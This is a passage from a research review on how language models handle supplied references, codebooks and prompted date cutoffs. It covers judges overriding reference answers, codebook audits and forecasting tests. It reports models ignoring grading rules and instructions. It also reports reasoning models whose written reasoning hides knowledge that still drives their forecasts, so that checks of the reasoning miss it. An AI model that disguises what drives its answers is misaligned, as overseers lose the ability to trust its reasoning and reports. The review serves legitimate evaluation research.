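| FreshQA, random | 32.8 | 21.5 | 28.4 | 35.0 | 39.6 |
| NQ-Open, plausible | 13.0 | 11.2 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
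| SciQ, plausible | 22.0 | 20.2 | 26.6 | 17.8 | 11.8 |
| PopQA, plausible | 10.9 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| FreshQA, plausible | 8.4 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The source limit cut the gap for random swaps by 30% to 40%. It cut the gap by only 5% to 14% for plausible swaps, which look much more like the errors and updates in a real answer key. Worked examples did less, even though they showed the judge accepting Joyce John II when the reference named him. They slightly widened every gap for plausible swaps.

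The choice of base prompt can matter more than a "use only these sources" instruction. With a grading prompt that another team published in 2023, GPT-4o's gaps on SciQ were 74.3 points for random swaps and 44.0 for plausible ones.

Telling GPT-4o to reason step by step reduced the gap for plausible swaps on all four question sets. For random swaps, it raised the gap on SciQ from 48.7 to 66.2 points but reduced it on PopQA from 27.1 to 15.7. The general contrast that Lee and colleagues describe between mild and severe conflict therefore doesn't hold on PopQA.

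Reasoning can probably have both effects because what the judge has already written influences what it writes next. Starting by comparing the candidate with the reference makes a verdict based on that comparison more likely, but if the judge starts by recalling the true answer, it may grade against that answer instead. In one example, the question is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and Bing Russell is both the reference answer and the candidate's. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the candidate repeated the error and that the answer should be Shere Khan, and then marked the candidate wrong. The judge is more likely to correct an absurd reference like this one than Jens Lehmann, which looks like a normal answer to a question about goalkeepers. This would also explain the PopQA results, since even a random name often looks normal there.

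Lee and colleagues read 50 such pieces of reasoning and found an explicit appeal to outside knowledge in every one. They had picked cases in which GPT-4o graded correctly without reasoning and incorrectly with it, so the sample shows how reasoning goes wrong but not how often. Experiments on ignoring known events have also found that outside knowledge can affect an answer even when the reasoning shows no sign of it. Lee and colleagues' step-by-step prompt also left out the source limit, so their study doesn't show whether combining the two would have kept the benefit of reasoning and prevented the corrections.

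### Whether a more capable judge does better

Lee and colleagues state that the problem persists as models become more capable, but what they compared was models of different sizes. Among models that answer without lengthy reasoning, their figures show no steady improvement with size. On SciQ with random swaps, for example, the gap grew from 42.3 points for Qwen 2.5 7B to 57.6 for the 72B version.

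The paper's other results contradict the broader claim. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the study, had a gap of 2.3 points on the same test and no gap above 2.8 on any of the question sets. Qwen 3 30B had a gap of 49.3 points without thinking and 13.8 with it. Size did help among the thinking models, since the 4B version had a gap of 40.0 points. It is fairer to say that more parameters alone do not solve the problem, but that training a model to reason apparently can, at least in larger models. However, the two 30B models are separate releases, so their training may differ in other ways, and a single GPT-5 result cannot show which part of its training made the difference.

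Trained reasoning and a request to "think step by step" evidently have different effects. The request made GPT-4o much worse on SciQ, while switching to the thinking version of Qwen 3 30B raised the share of matching answers it accepted from 14.7% to 94.4%. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that, for judging in general, thinking models were more accurate than the same models without thinking, and better prompts did not close the gap. It did not test references that contradict the judge.

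Reasoning doesn't help every grading task, though. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared judges with and without it and found that it helped most where the judge had to check intermediate steps, as in mathematics and code. On factual recall and short answers, the two kinds of judge usually agreed. Reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy because the judge brought in irrelevant considerations, much as happened with Mowgli.

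### A judge told not to check facts

Sun and colleagues, whose multiple-choice tests showed that models rely on memory even when told to use only a passage, also studied grading. Their prompt told the judge, GPT-4o, not to check facts or rely on world knowledge, to assume the reference was correct, and to tolerate false details as long as the main answer was right.

Two people and GPT-4o graded the same 50 answers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

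$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. Kappa was 0.90 between the two people and averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and each person. With only 50 answers, that is a small difference. If chance agreement were 50%, it would come to about three answers.

The disagreements are more informative than the score. One question asked whether you can treat a toothache at home without seeing a dentist, and the reference said yes. The candidate agreed that most causes can be treated at home, then recommended sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o acknowledged the agreement but still marked the answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous. This overrode the grading rule, though most people would welcome the same reaction in a medical chatbot.

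Sun and colleagues also suggest that judges built on newer models may be more biased. They cite two of GPT-5.2's results on the other tasks. It consistently held one answer on more questions than any other model tested, and its performance fell the most when it had to answer from memory despite a plausible passage that contradicted the remembered answer.

The argument doesn't work, because more firmly held answers create more opportunities for conflict but don't show whether the model will follow its own answer or the supplied text. The steep fall happened because GPT-5.2 followed the passage when it was supposed to ignore it, and a judge with that tendency would follow a reference too readily. The passage-only task supports the worry better, because GPT-5.2 did much worse on it when the passage was implausible. But Sun and colleagues never used GPT-5.2 as a judge, and the nearest model that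 Lee and colleagues tested, GPT-5, was the best of their thirteen.

### What a judge does with no source or the wrong one

Swapping the reference tests whether a judge will accept a source that contradicts its own knowledge. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, studied the effect of a missing or irrelevant source. They used answers that assistants had written from retrieved passages, and human annotators had marked the errors in those answers. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for errors under three conditions.

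| Material shown with the answer | Marked errors found (%) | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 60.7 | 12.4 |
| Source for a different question | 76.1 | 20.9 |
| True source | 92.3 | 7.5 |

The counts are high partly because they pool complaints from three runs. The right-hand column is more reliable than the middle one because every complaint about an error-free answer is false by definition. The middle column depends on a small language model's judgment of whether each complaint referred to a marked error. On a larger sample, a stricter matching rule removed the advantage of the true source.

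The judge flagged more problems without a source than with the true source, and an irrelevant source increased the number of flags by a further 69%. It found more errors with the irrelevant source because it flagged more text, some of which happened to be wrong. A user who attaches the wrong document to a grading prompt may therefore get harsher grading, with no warning that the document is unrelated to the answer.

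Another of their experiments suggests how outside knowledge enters the grading. On a set of short factual questions, a judge flagged 20% of correct answers as false when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. Kumar and colleagues think the question prompted the judge to produce its own answer and use it as an unofficial reference. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this remains a guess. If it is right, leaving out the question might help in grading tasks where the reference makes sense on its own.

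On the same set of questions, supplying the reference answer worked well. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of false and correct answers that the judge classified properly, was 0.645 with the question alone and 0.919 with the reference added. On news summaries, adding a reference made the judge less accurate. It scored 0.769 with the original article, but when the researchers added a correct summary written by a person, the score fell to 0.618 and the share of correct sentences that the judge flagged rose from 31% to 70%. The judge relied on the reference too much, apparently treating whatever it omitted as an error, even though a good summary leaves out many true things. A reference is a sound standard only when no other answer is acceptable.

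### Ordinary references and wrong ones

Few real answer keys contain errors as obvious as naming Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy. Lee and colleagues defend their artificial references by arguing that a judge should follow the instruction whatever the reference says. That is reasonable for a test of obedience, but the gaps they found are not error rates for everyday grading. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) gives a rough idea of those. It reports a check of 30 verdicts that Gemini 2.5 Flash had reached with ordinary references. The check found one error, in which the judge had ignored the reference and accepted an answer that fitted another reading of an ambiguous question. One error in 30 is encouraging, though a sample this small is compatible with a true rate above 10%.

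In ordinary use, the reference may be the bigger problem. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people fact-check 400 answers from a public collection already graded against references. They estimate that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect were correct, and had usually been mismarked because the reference list was incomplete or out of date. Only about 4% of the answers marked correct were incorrect.

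A judge that uses only the supplied references reproduces these mistakes. On 26 correct answers that had failed when graded against the references, judges that saw only the references gave average scores of about 0.3 out of 1, while judges that also saw retrieved facts gave between 0.65 and 0.78. Feng and colleagues therefore built a grader that uses outside knowledge in a fixed order. It accepts an answer that matches the reference unless the answer also contains a serious factual error. If the answer doesn't match, the grader checks it against facts retrieved from Wikipedia, and if those facts don't cover the answer, it falls back on the judge's own knowledge.

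With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge, this grader took an average of 0.08 off the score of a correct answer, compared with 0.20 for a judge that gave right-or-wrong verdicts from the references alone. It also gave wrong answers more credit, an average of 0.07 instead of 0.03. For a general knowledge quiz, the smaller penalty on correct answers probably outweighs the extra credit for wrong ones. The grader would not suit the tax office, because an employee who had not read the new rules could earn a mark if a Wikipedia page still gave the old threshold.

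## Experiments on classifying by supplied definitions and rules

A reference answer settles one question, whereas a codebook gives a general definition and the model has to work out which texts fit it. Most texts, like the political scientist's marches and rallies, get the same label under the definition as under the everyday meaning of the category's name, so high accuracy doesn't show which of the two a model used. If her definition differs from everyday usage only on strikes, and strikes make up 5% of her reports, a model that ignores the definition can still be 95% accurate.

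In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models news reports and asked what kind of action one party had directed at another. They scored the answers with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every category equal weight. With only a list of label names, the models told cooperation from conflict nearly as well as they did with a detailed codebook, averaging 0.893 compared with 0.914.

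The codebook mattered more when the models had to choose among all 15 categories, where it raised the average score from 0.457 to 0.633. Some of these categories depend on rules that can't be guessed from their names. For example, staging a hunger strike counts as PROTEST, but announcing one counts as THREATEN, and ending one after negotiations counts as YIELD. But the models did not apply the definitions consistently. When the researchers reversed the order of the codebook's entries and changed nothing else, 21.2% of the labels in a sample of 312 examples changed.

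### Testing whether a model uses the codebook

Several of the tests now in use come from *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024). Halterman and Keith collected three codebooks and hand-coded texts: news reports of protests in the United States, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party platforms. They then tested open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

Some of the researchers' tests check only whether a model can find things in the codebook. In one, they pasted in a definition word for word and asked which label it belonged to. Three of the four models did this well.

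Other tests check whether the model applies the definitions it looks up. In one, the researchers added a note to the codebook that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added the sentence "And we also support elephants" to the document. They tested every combination of original and altered codebook and document. A model that follows the codebook should reject the category only when both the note and the elephant are present. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the two models that went on to this stage, did poorly. Both models were also less accurate when the researchers replaced the label names with neutral ones such as LABEL_1 or shuffled the names among the definitions. So a model that can look up a definition may still not use it to classify a text.

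Mistral's individual errors also suggest that it relied on the names of the labels more than on their definitions. It assigned a party's promise of more education funding to WELFARE_POSITIVE, although the codebook excludes education from that label. It labelled an event RALLY when the event matched the definition of DEMONSTRATION but the report's first sentence contained the word "rally". And after the researchers had removed the clarifications and examples from the Pakistan codebook, removing the definitions as well made Mistral slightly more accurate.

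### Definitions moved to different labels

Shuffling the names shows that a model depends on them, but a drop in accuracy doesn't reveal what the model did instead. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, turned the test into an audit that does. They used the same three collections and moved every definition to a different label. If the original codebook pairs definition $d_j$ with label $\ell_j$, the altered one pairs it with

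$$\ell_{\pi(j)}, \qquad \pi(j) \neq j \text{ for every } j$$

where $\pi$ is a rearrangement of the labels.

Suppose the definition of a march now appears under the label RALLY, and human coders labelled a report MARCH. If the model answers RALLY, its answer matches the new definition, while MARCH matches the original codebook. Any other label on the list matches neither, and an answer not on the list is invalid. The table gives the average percentages for Mistral 7B over ten rearrangements, with 1,000 texts from each collection.

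| Texts | New definition | Original label | Neither | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest events | 10.75 | 55.80 | 32.35 | 1.10 |
| Political violence | 12.87 | 20.93 | 65.34 | 0.86 |
| Party platforms | 3.24 | 30.25 | 57.94 | 8.57 |

The figures for the new definitions are close to what random guessing would give. A random guess would match the new definition 12.5% of the time with the protest codebook's eight labels, 8.3% with the twelve labels for political violence, and 2.0% with the 49 labels for party platforms.

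The rearranged definitions evidently changed Mistral's usual answers without leading it to the new ones. With the normal codebook, its weighted F1 (which gives common categories more weight) was about 0.55 on political violence. With the rearranged definitions, its answers matched the original labels only 21% of the time. F1 isn't the same as a percentage of matching labels, but the fall is too large to be explained by that difference.

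Using a larger model helped only partly. In a test with 200 texts per collection and a single rearrangement, Llama 3.3 70B followed the new definition for 24.5% of protest events and 24.5% of reports of political violence, compared with 57.0% and 45.0% for the original labels. It never followed the new definition on party platforms. Llama 3.3 is now two years old, and the other models in the audit are older or much smaller, so these rates may not hold for current models.

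The test is also extreme, because a codebook that defines RALLY as a march looks like a misprint, and a careful human coder might well correct it. Real codebooks usually narrow or widen the meaning of a familiar word, as the political scientist's does when it excludes strikes. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their audit tests whether a model adopts a new pairing of names and definitions, not whether it can learn a new boundary for a category. They also did not have human coders try the rearranged codebooks, so it is unclear how well people would do.

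The audit also does not test an instruction to use only certain sources. Its prompt gives the model the role of an expert political scientist and includes the instruction to "use only the provided Labels", which restricts the answers the model may give but not the knowledge it may use to choose among them.

### Fine-tuning and labelled examples

A researcher whose model scores poorly can fine-tune it by training it further on texts that people have already coded. Halterman and Keith found that fine-tuning raised Mistral's F1 on political violence from 0.53 to 0.82, and presented it as a way to make models better at following codebook instructions. To check whether the gain came from closer use of the definitions, Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each of the three collections and repeated the audit.

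Accuracy with the normal codebook rose in all six cases. In the audit, agreement with the original labels also rose in all six, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. Agreement with the new definitions fell for both models on protest events and rose reliably only for Llama on party platforms, by 2.0 points. This makes sense because the training texts always came with their original labels, so a model could learn the right answers without using the definitions. Training on many codebooks that define the same label differently might have another effect, but the study didn't include such training.

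Putting labelled examples in the prompt can raise accuracy with fewer resources. For each text, Mishra and colleagues retrieved between 8 and 20 similar human-coded texts and showed them to the model with their labels. On political violence, this raised Mistral's F1 from 0.55 to 0.77. Choosing the most common label among the retrieved examples, without a language model, achieved about 90% of that gain and about 75% of the gain on party platforms.

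To test whether the models followed the examples or the definitions, the researchers swapped the definitions of two labels in each collection, such as PROTEST and RALLY. They kept the original example labels in one condition and changed them to match the swapped definitions in another. The scores are weighted F1, and those in the last two columns measure agreement with the swapped definitions.

| Model and texts | Nothing swapped | Definitions swapped | Definitions and example labels swapped |
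|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, protest events | 0.677 | 0.221 | 0.567 |
| Mistral 7B, political violence | 0.774 | 0.370 | 0.739 |
| Mistral 7B, party platforms | 0.551 | 0.415 | 0.529 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, protest events | 0.639 | 0.279 | 0.597 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, political violence | 0.806 | 0.392 | 0.793 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, party platforms | 0.570 | 0.433 | 0.563 |

The effect on party platforms is smaller partly because the two swapped labels covered only about 18% of those texts, compared with 87% of the protest events. In every row, changing the example labels brought the score most of the way back to normal. So the models could use a familiar name in an unfamiliar sense if they were given examples of that use.

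Definitions can also limit the effect of mislabeled examples. The researchers swapped only the example labels and counted how often a model switched between the two labels. On party platforms, Llama 3.3 70B switched in 71% of the relevant cases without a codebook and 9% with the original codebook in the prompt. On political violence, the rate fell only from 89% to 79%.

If the political scientist revises her codebook so that strikes no longer count as protests, but keeps her old examples in the prompt, the model may follow the labels on those examples instead of her new definition. It would then appear to be relying on outside knowledge when it was following other material in the prompt.

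### Changing only the definition

Mamaev and colleagues' comparison of competing definitions is much closer to ordinary research than experiments that attach definitions to the wrong names. It used 25 published definitions of six concepts. Three recent models, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5, chose between the labels INCLUDE, EXCLUDE and INDETERMINATE.

For two definitions $d$ and $d'$, the disagreement rate is

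$$\delta(d, d') = \frac{\text{number of texts that get different labels under } d \text{ and } d'}{\text{number of texts labelled under both}}$$

Mamaev and colleagues call the average rate over all pairs of competing definitions the definition sensitivity. Any rewording can change some labels, so they also paraphrased some definitions without altering their rules. The average disagreement between wordings of the same definition is the paraphrase floor. Each cell below gives the definition sensitivity, then the paraphrase floor, in percent.

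| Concept | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5 / 5.6 | 44.1 / 8.7 | 47.1 / 12.0 |
| Assassination | 53.7 / 11.7 | 40.3 / 15.2 | 48.6 / 12.1 |
| Terrorism | 41.1 / 13.8 | 22.1 / 10.9 | 38.8 / 13.9 |
| Hate speech | 3.4 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 2.2 | 2.9 / 1.4 |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9 / 7.6 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 21.0 / 11.8 |
| Fake news | 17.2 / 9.7 | 14.3 / 4.9 | 61.0 / 22.2 |

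A new definition always changed more labels than a paraphrase did, so these models responded to the content of the definitions. The 61.0% for Sonnet on fake news is misleading, though, because the texts were single claims with too little information to apply the definitions, and Sonnet tended to give every claim in a batch of up to 50 the same label. When it relabelled one batch with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed.

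The Crowd Counting Consortium's 2024 definition of a protest excludes labour strikes that its 2021 definition covered. When the researchers switched from the old definition to the new one, most of the labels that changed went from INCLUDE to EXCLUDE. Gemma changed 264 labels in that direction and 10 in the other, Qwen 284 and 8, and Sonnet 309 and 14. One of the texts describes dozens of nurses picketing a hospital at the start of a strike over staffing and pay. A model might override the political scientist's definition in a case like this, but all three included the text under the old definition and excluded it under the new one, and their explanations cited the new exclusion.

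Another comparison can reveal errors even when the right label is unknown. One definition of assassination counts both failed and successful attempts, while a stricter version requires that the target be killed. Any text that meets the stricter definition must also meet the broader one. Of the texts that each model included under the stricter definition, between 4.5% and 9.6%, depending on the model, did not get the same label under the broader one. These contradictions could come from outside knowledge, but they could also be random. When the researchers gave Sonnet some of the same assassination texts and prompts again, 12.2% of its labels changed, about as many as after a paraphrase.

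A model can have high definition sensitivity without using only the definition, because a model that combined the definition with its own idea of a protest would also change many labels when the definition changed. Mamaev and colleagues suggest that low sensitivity, close to the paraphrase floor, probably means the model is relying on its own notion of the concept, but the definitions may also agree on the texts in question. In the hate speech collection, for example, no definition led any model to include more than 3.3% of the texts, so changing the definition could change few labels. The researchers deliberately chose many borderline cases for protest and assassination, and they reused the assassination texts for terrorism, so the figures for these three concepts are probably higher than in an ordinary sample.

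These results are much more encouraging than the audit's. Newer models may be one reason, but the tasks also differ. Mamaev and colleagues used definitions that researchers actually hold, and INCLUDE and EXCLUDE have no everyday meaning that conflicts with a definition of protest. Running the audit on the three newer models would show how much of the difference comes from the models.

### When the model already has a similar concept

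A model may follow a definition more easily if it is close to the model's own. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested this with toxic language, which research teams define as anything from attacks on protected groups to disruptive behaviour in online games. They asked nine models questions such as "In your own words, what makes content toxic?" and measured how similar each reply was to the definition used for each of six collections of labelled texts.

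Within a collection, models whose own concept of toxicity was closer to the definition tended to label the texts more accurately, with a partial correlation of 0.41. The relationship remained positive when the prompt supplied the definition. Measures of whether a model had memorised the texts showed no such relationship. This fits the idea that a model's own concept still affects its labels after it has read a supplied definition, although more capable models may be better at both describing toxicity and labelling it.

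Casanova and colleagues also looked at texts that the models labelled wrongly when the prompt contained only the name of the category. They calculated a rescue rate,

$$P(\text{correct with the fuller prompt} \mid \text{wrong with the name alone})$$

Adding definitions or examples, or refining the prompts automatically, corrected only 34.8% of the errors, and the models' high-confidence errors were especially hard to correct. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the human labels, which no prompt could correct.

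When the researchers supplied a definition from a different collection, the models' labels shifted systematically, but their stated confidence did not fall. A user therefore can't rely on low confidence to reveal when a model's concept differs from the supplied definition.

*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) compared how GPT-4, Llama 3, Phi-3 and Mistral 7B performed on general and specialist tasks. The general task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The specialist tasks included detecting hate speech and sorting mental health posts by the aspect of well-being they concern. The researchers scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

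Adding correct definitions to the prompt made all four models worse on the general task. GPT-4 fell from 0.86 to 0.80 and Mistral from 0.57 to 0.32. On hate speech, definitions helped all four, though GPT-4 rose only from 0.33 to 0.36. On mental health posts, GPT-4 and Phi-3 improved, Mistral stayed the same, and Llama fell from 0.29 to 0.16. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that definitions are more useful in specialist fields, where models have less knowledge of their own. That is plausible, but the mental health results support it only weakly.

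They also swapped the definitions among the labels. On the general task, GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the correct pairing and an average of 0.74 with the swapped ones. The researchers interpret drops like this as a sign that models generally put the supplied definitions first. But if they scored the answers against the original labels, as their description implies, GPT-4 seems to have mostly kept to the labels' original meanings. With three equally common labels, a model that followed the swapped definitions perfectly would score 0 when two definitions changed places and −0.5 when all three did, for an average of −0.2 over the five possible rearrangements.

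GPT-4 depended more on the definitions for mental health posts, where its score fell from 0.35 to 0.17. But small differences in this study deserve little weight, because the paper reports GPT-4's score on these posts with correct definitions as 0.35, 0.38 or 0.46 in different places.

In another condition, the definitions were plainly false. For example, one defined a contradiction as a sentence that must be true. On the general task, GPT-4 detected the error and declined to answer. This is more useful to someone who has made a mistake in a codebook than a model that follows the wrong definition or corrects it without saying so.

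### How models compare with human coders

The strongest evidence for using models to apply codebooks comes from Nakamura, Tan and Yean's *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026). They took one yes-or-no coding task from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts for each task. The three researchers, all doctoral students trained in political science, coded the texts independently, as did 13 models released between May 2024 and April 2026, using the same codebooks.

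The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

An alpha of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the seven tasks on which people agreed more, alpha averaged 0.61 among the three people. Between models and people, it ranged from 0.47 to 0.64, excluding Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse. In the other seven tasks, alpha averaged 0.28 among the people and ranged from 0.29 to 0.44 between the same models and people.

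People and models also had trouble with the same texts. Nakamura and colleagues compared each model with one person at a time and sorted the texts by whether the other two people agreed. In the seven more reliable tasks, the models matched that person on 89% of the texts where the other two agreed, but on only 66% where they disagreed. So when a model's label differs from a person's, the text or the codebook may be unclear, and the model may not have made a mistake.

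The researchers then rewrote one of the vaguer codebooks with clearer definitions, explicit exclusions and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among the people, measured by alpha, rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64 with the people, so both groups evidently used the new rules. Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B did worse with the longer instructions, which is another reason not to generalise from audits of small models. Nakamura and colleagues also report that once a codebook is clear, assigning the model a role adds little compared with explicit classification rules.

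This is good evidence that recent models can produce labels of about the same quality as careful people. It is weaker evidence that they work only from the definition, because two coders who both rely on the everyday meaning of a word will agree, whether they are people or models. The researchers also wrote the codebooks with help from GPT-5.5, using descriptions in the published articles, which may have brought the definitions closer to how models already understand the concepts. But they found similar results in three studies with original, more detailed codebooks. The human coders had no training or practice round, so a trained team might agree more often.

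Human coders also use knowledge that the codebook doesn't contain. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) gives the example of a codebook for deciding whether politicians claim credit for decisions made at European summits. The original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original coders' consistency probably came partly from a shared understanding that nobody had written down.

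Tai and Li therefore recommend reading a few of the disputed texts before concluding that the model is wrong. If the written rule clearly supports the human label, the model made an error. If the rule supports the model's answer, the human label is suspect. If the rule is incomplete or inconsistent, the codebook needs revision. If only a new substantive criterion would settle the case, the researcher has to decide what the concept should cover. Tai and Li applied this procedure to the Pakistan and European codebooks, and their revisions reduced the targeted errors on texts they had not used when writing the revisions.

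If the definition never mentions strikes, the model has to rely on something outside the definition to decide how to treat them. Telling it more firmly to use only the definition won't supply the missing rule.

### Statutes and medical criteria

Researchers can run the same experiment in law by writing statutes that no model has seen. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek et al., 2023) found that GPT-3 did poorly on straightforward questions about simple invented statutes. GPT-3 is far behind current models, so the result is mainly of historical interest. Even with a newer model, this design could not test whether the model prefers remembered law to the supplied text, because it has no learned version of an invented statute to fall back on. Its mistakes would instead show difficulty in applying rules.

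Detecting an override requires an altered version of a real rule and cases that have different outcomes under the two versions. For the tax office's new threshold, those cases are businesses with a turnover between 85,000 and 90,000.

The criteria for admitting patients to clinical trials work much like a codebook. Under the scheme in *Cohort Discovery* (Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), a patient is eligible if they meet every inclusion criterion and no exclusion criterion. Researchers usually test models by comparing their decisions with those of medical experts or with records of past trials. One system the paper describes checked patients' records against a single trial's criteria and was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 89.1% for trained staff without a medical licence.

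That result is useful, but it doesn't show whether the system applied the trial's criteria or a general understanding of the conditions they name. The system was 97.9% accurate on the criterion of symptomatic heart failure, but the ordinary medical meaning of that term may be enough to decide most such cases. A stricter test would change one detail of a criterion, such as the minimum value of a laboratory result, without changing the patients' records. The decision should then change for patients who fall between the old and new values, and for no one else. The same approach would work for a clinical guideline that departs from common practice, as long as the test includes patients who would be treated differently under the guideline.

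## Experiments in which the model must ignore events after a date

Altering a definition can show that a model ignored the supplied text, but not how it would have answered if it had never learned the barred facts. A model's forecasts of events after its training cutoff, the date on which its training data end, provide a baseline because it can't have learned their outcomes. Researchers can then tell it to forecast earlier events, whose outcomes it has probably learned, while ignoring everything after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this simulated ignorance, as opposed to the true ignorance of a model that never learned the outcome. If both sets of events are equally hard to forecast but the model does better on the earlier ones, outside knowledge has probably leaked into its forecasts.

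An instruction to ignore events after a date is a prompted cutoff. Researchers use it to test models on past events, which are plentiful, because testing on the real future can take years. The model may use what it knows about the world up to that date but nothing later, so it has to sort its own knowledge by date. The protest prompt, by contrast, bars nearly everything the model knows about an event. Sorting knowledge by date may be harder than keeping to a supplied text.

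### Forecasts by nine models

Li and colleagues scored forecasts with the Brier score,

$$B = (p - y)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to "yes", and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 0.67 that a country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025. No country did, so the forecast scored (0.67 − 0)² = 0.449. A forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25, so this one did worse than a shrug.

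The researchers gave nine models about 470 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. About 200 were resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs (April 2024), and about 275 after the latest (January 2025). The models answered each question three times in each of four conditions: with or without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, and with or without a request to reason step by step.

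The main result is the share of a gap that the prompted cutoff closed:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{B_{\text{early, cutoff}} - B_{\text{early, no cutoff}}}{B_{\text{later, cutoff}} - B_{\text{early, no cutoff}}}$$

Suppose a model averages 0.10 on the early questions when it can use what it knows, and 0.20 on the later ones. An instruction that fully blocked this knowledge would worsen the early score to 0.20. An instruction that worsens it to 0.148 closes 48% of the gap.

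Li and colleagues found those percentages across the nine models when they asked for direct answers. The 52% is the share of the models' advantage on known events that remained after the instruction, not a drop in accuracy or the share of forecasts that leaked. In Brier points, the remaining gap averaged 0.064 for the six models the researchers classed as ordinary and 0.086 for the three reasoning models.

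The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions, leaving 0.010 points, but only 33% for politics and geopolitics questions, leaving 0.111. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events such as elections are harder to suppress because they leave a stronger trace in the model. They didn't test this, but it fits the finding in *ClashEval* that models are less likely to change an answer when they are more confident in it.

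### Why clean reasoning proves little

A model's written reasoning may not reveal leakage. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check the step-by-step reasoning on early questions for anything that nobody could have known before the prompted cutoff. It found no such reference in 98.8% of the reasoning models' texts and 98.2% of the other models' texts, and human readers agreed with GPT-4o on 94% of a sample of 36. Yet the gap remained, and it was slightly larger with step-by-step reasoning than with direct answers (0.097 versus 0.086 for the reasoning models, and 0.067 versus 0.064 for the others).

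This is possible because a model can leave a fact out of its text while the fact still influences its answer. The same weights produce the reasoning and the final probability. If they favour a particular outcome, the model may choose historical parallels that point towards it, or answer 4% where the same parallels would also have supported 15%, without writing anything forbidden. Asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the rarity of quick ceasefires, mentioned a rough starting range of 10–20%, and answered 4%. Nothing in that reasoning breaks the rule. A careful forecaster in 2023 could well have said 4% too, so this forecast alone can't show whether there was leakage. Only the pattern over hundreds of questions shows that the models did better than they should have.

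Some leaks are visible in the model's reasoning. When asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 1, and its reasoning included the fact that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified the accession. An audit of the reasoning can catch this kind of leak, but it can't rule out that knowledge of later events affected the answer without being mentioned. Reasoning with no visible leak is therefore not evidence that the model ignored events after the date.

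Li and colleagues suggest that the gap is larger in reasoning models because training rewards these models both for following instructions in their reasoning and for reaching correct answers. On their account, a model that already knows the outcome can do both by building an argument for it that appears not to rely on that knowledge. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the three reasoning models may simply have known more about the events. The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate reasoning models from ordinary ones, because the ordinary group includes OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released as reasoning models.

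### Whether the later questions were harder

Li and colleagues used human forecasts on Metaculus to check whether events from 2025 were harder to forecast than events from 2023, regardless of what the models knew. Counting only predictions from the first two weeks of each question, people scored 0.232 on the early questions and 0.243 on the later ones, a difference of 0.011. The paper compares this with a difference of 0.13 for the models, which looks like the gap without the prompted cutoff. With the cutoff, the models' gap was about 0.07, still several times the human one.

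The human record doesn't fully resolve the objection. Human forecasters started from the news on the day a question opened, but a model that ignored everything after 1 January 2023 would have to forecast up to 15 months ahead for the early questions and more than two years ahead for the later ones. Such a model might therefore do worse on the later set even though it followed the instruction.

A comparison of two models controls better for question difficulty. GPT-5.1's training data end in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's end around the turn of the year. GPT-5.1 was therefore truly ignorant of the answers to questions from the last quarter of 2024, while DeepSeek had to simulate ignorance. On these questions, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions from after both cutoffs, DeepSeek scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21, so DeepSeek isn't the better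 forecaster in general. Each model's scores also worsened abruptly at its own training cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek, and difficulty alone would not produce jumps at two different dates.

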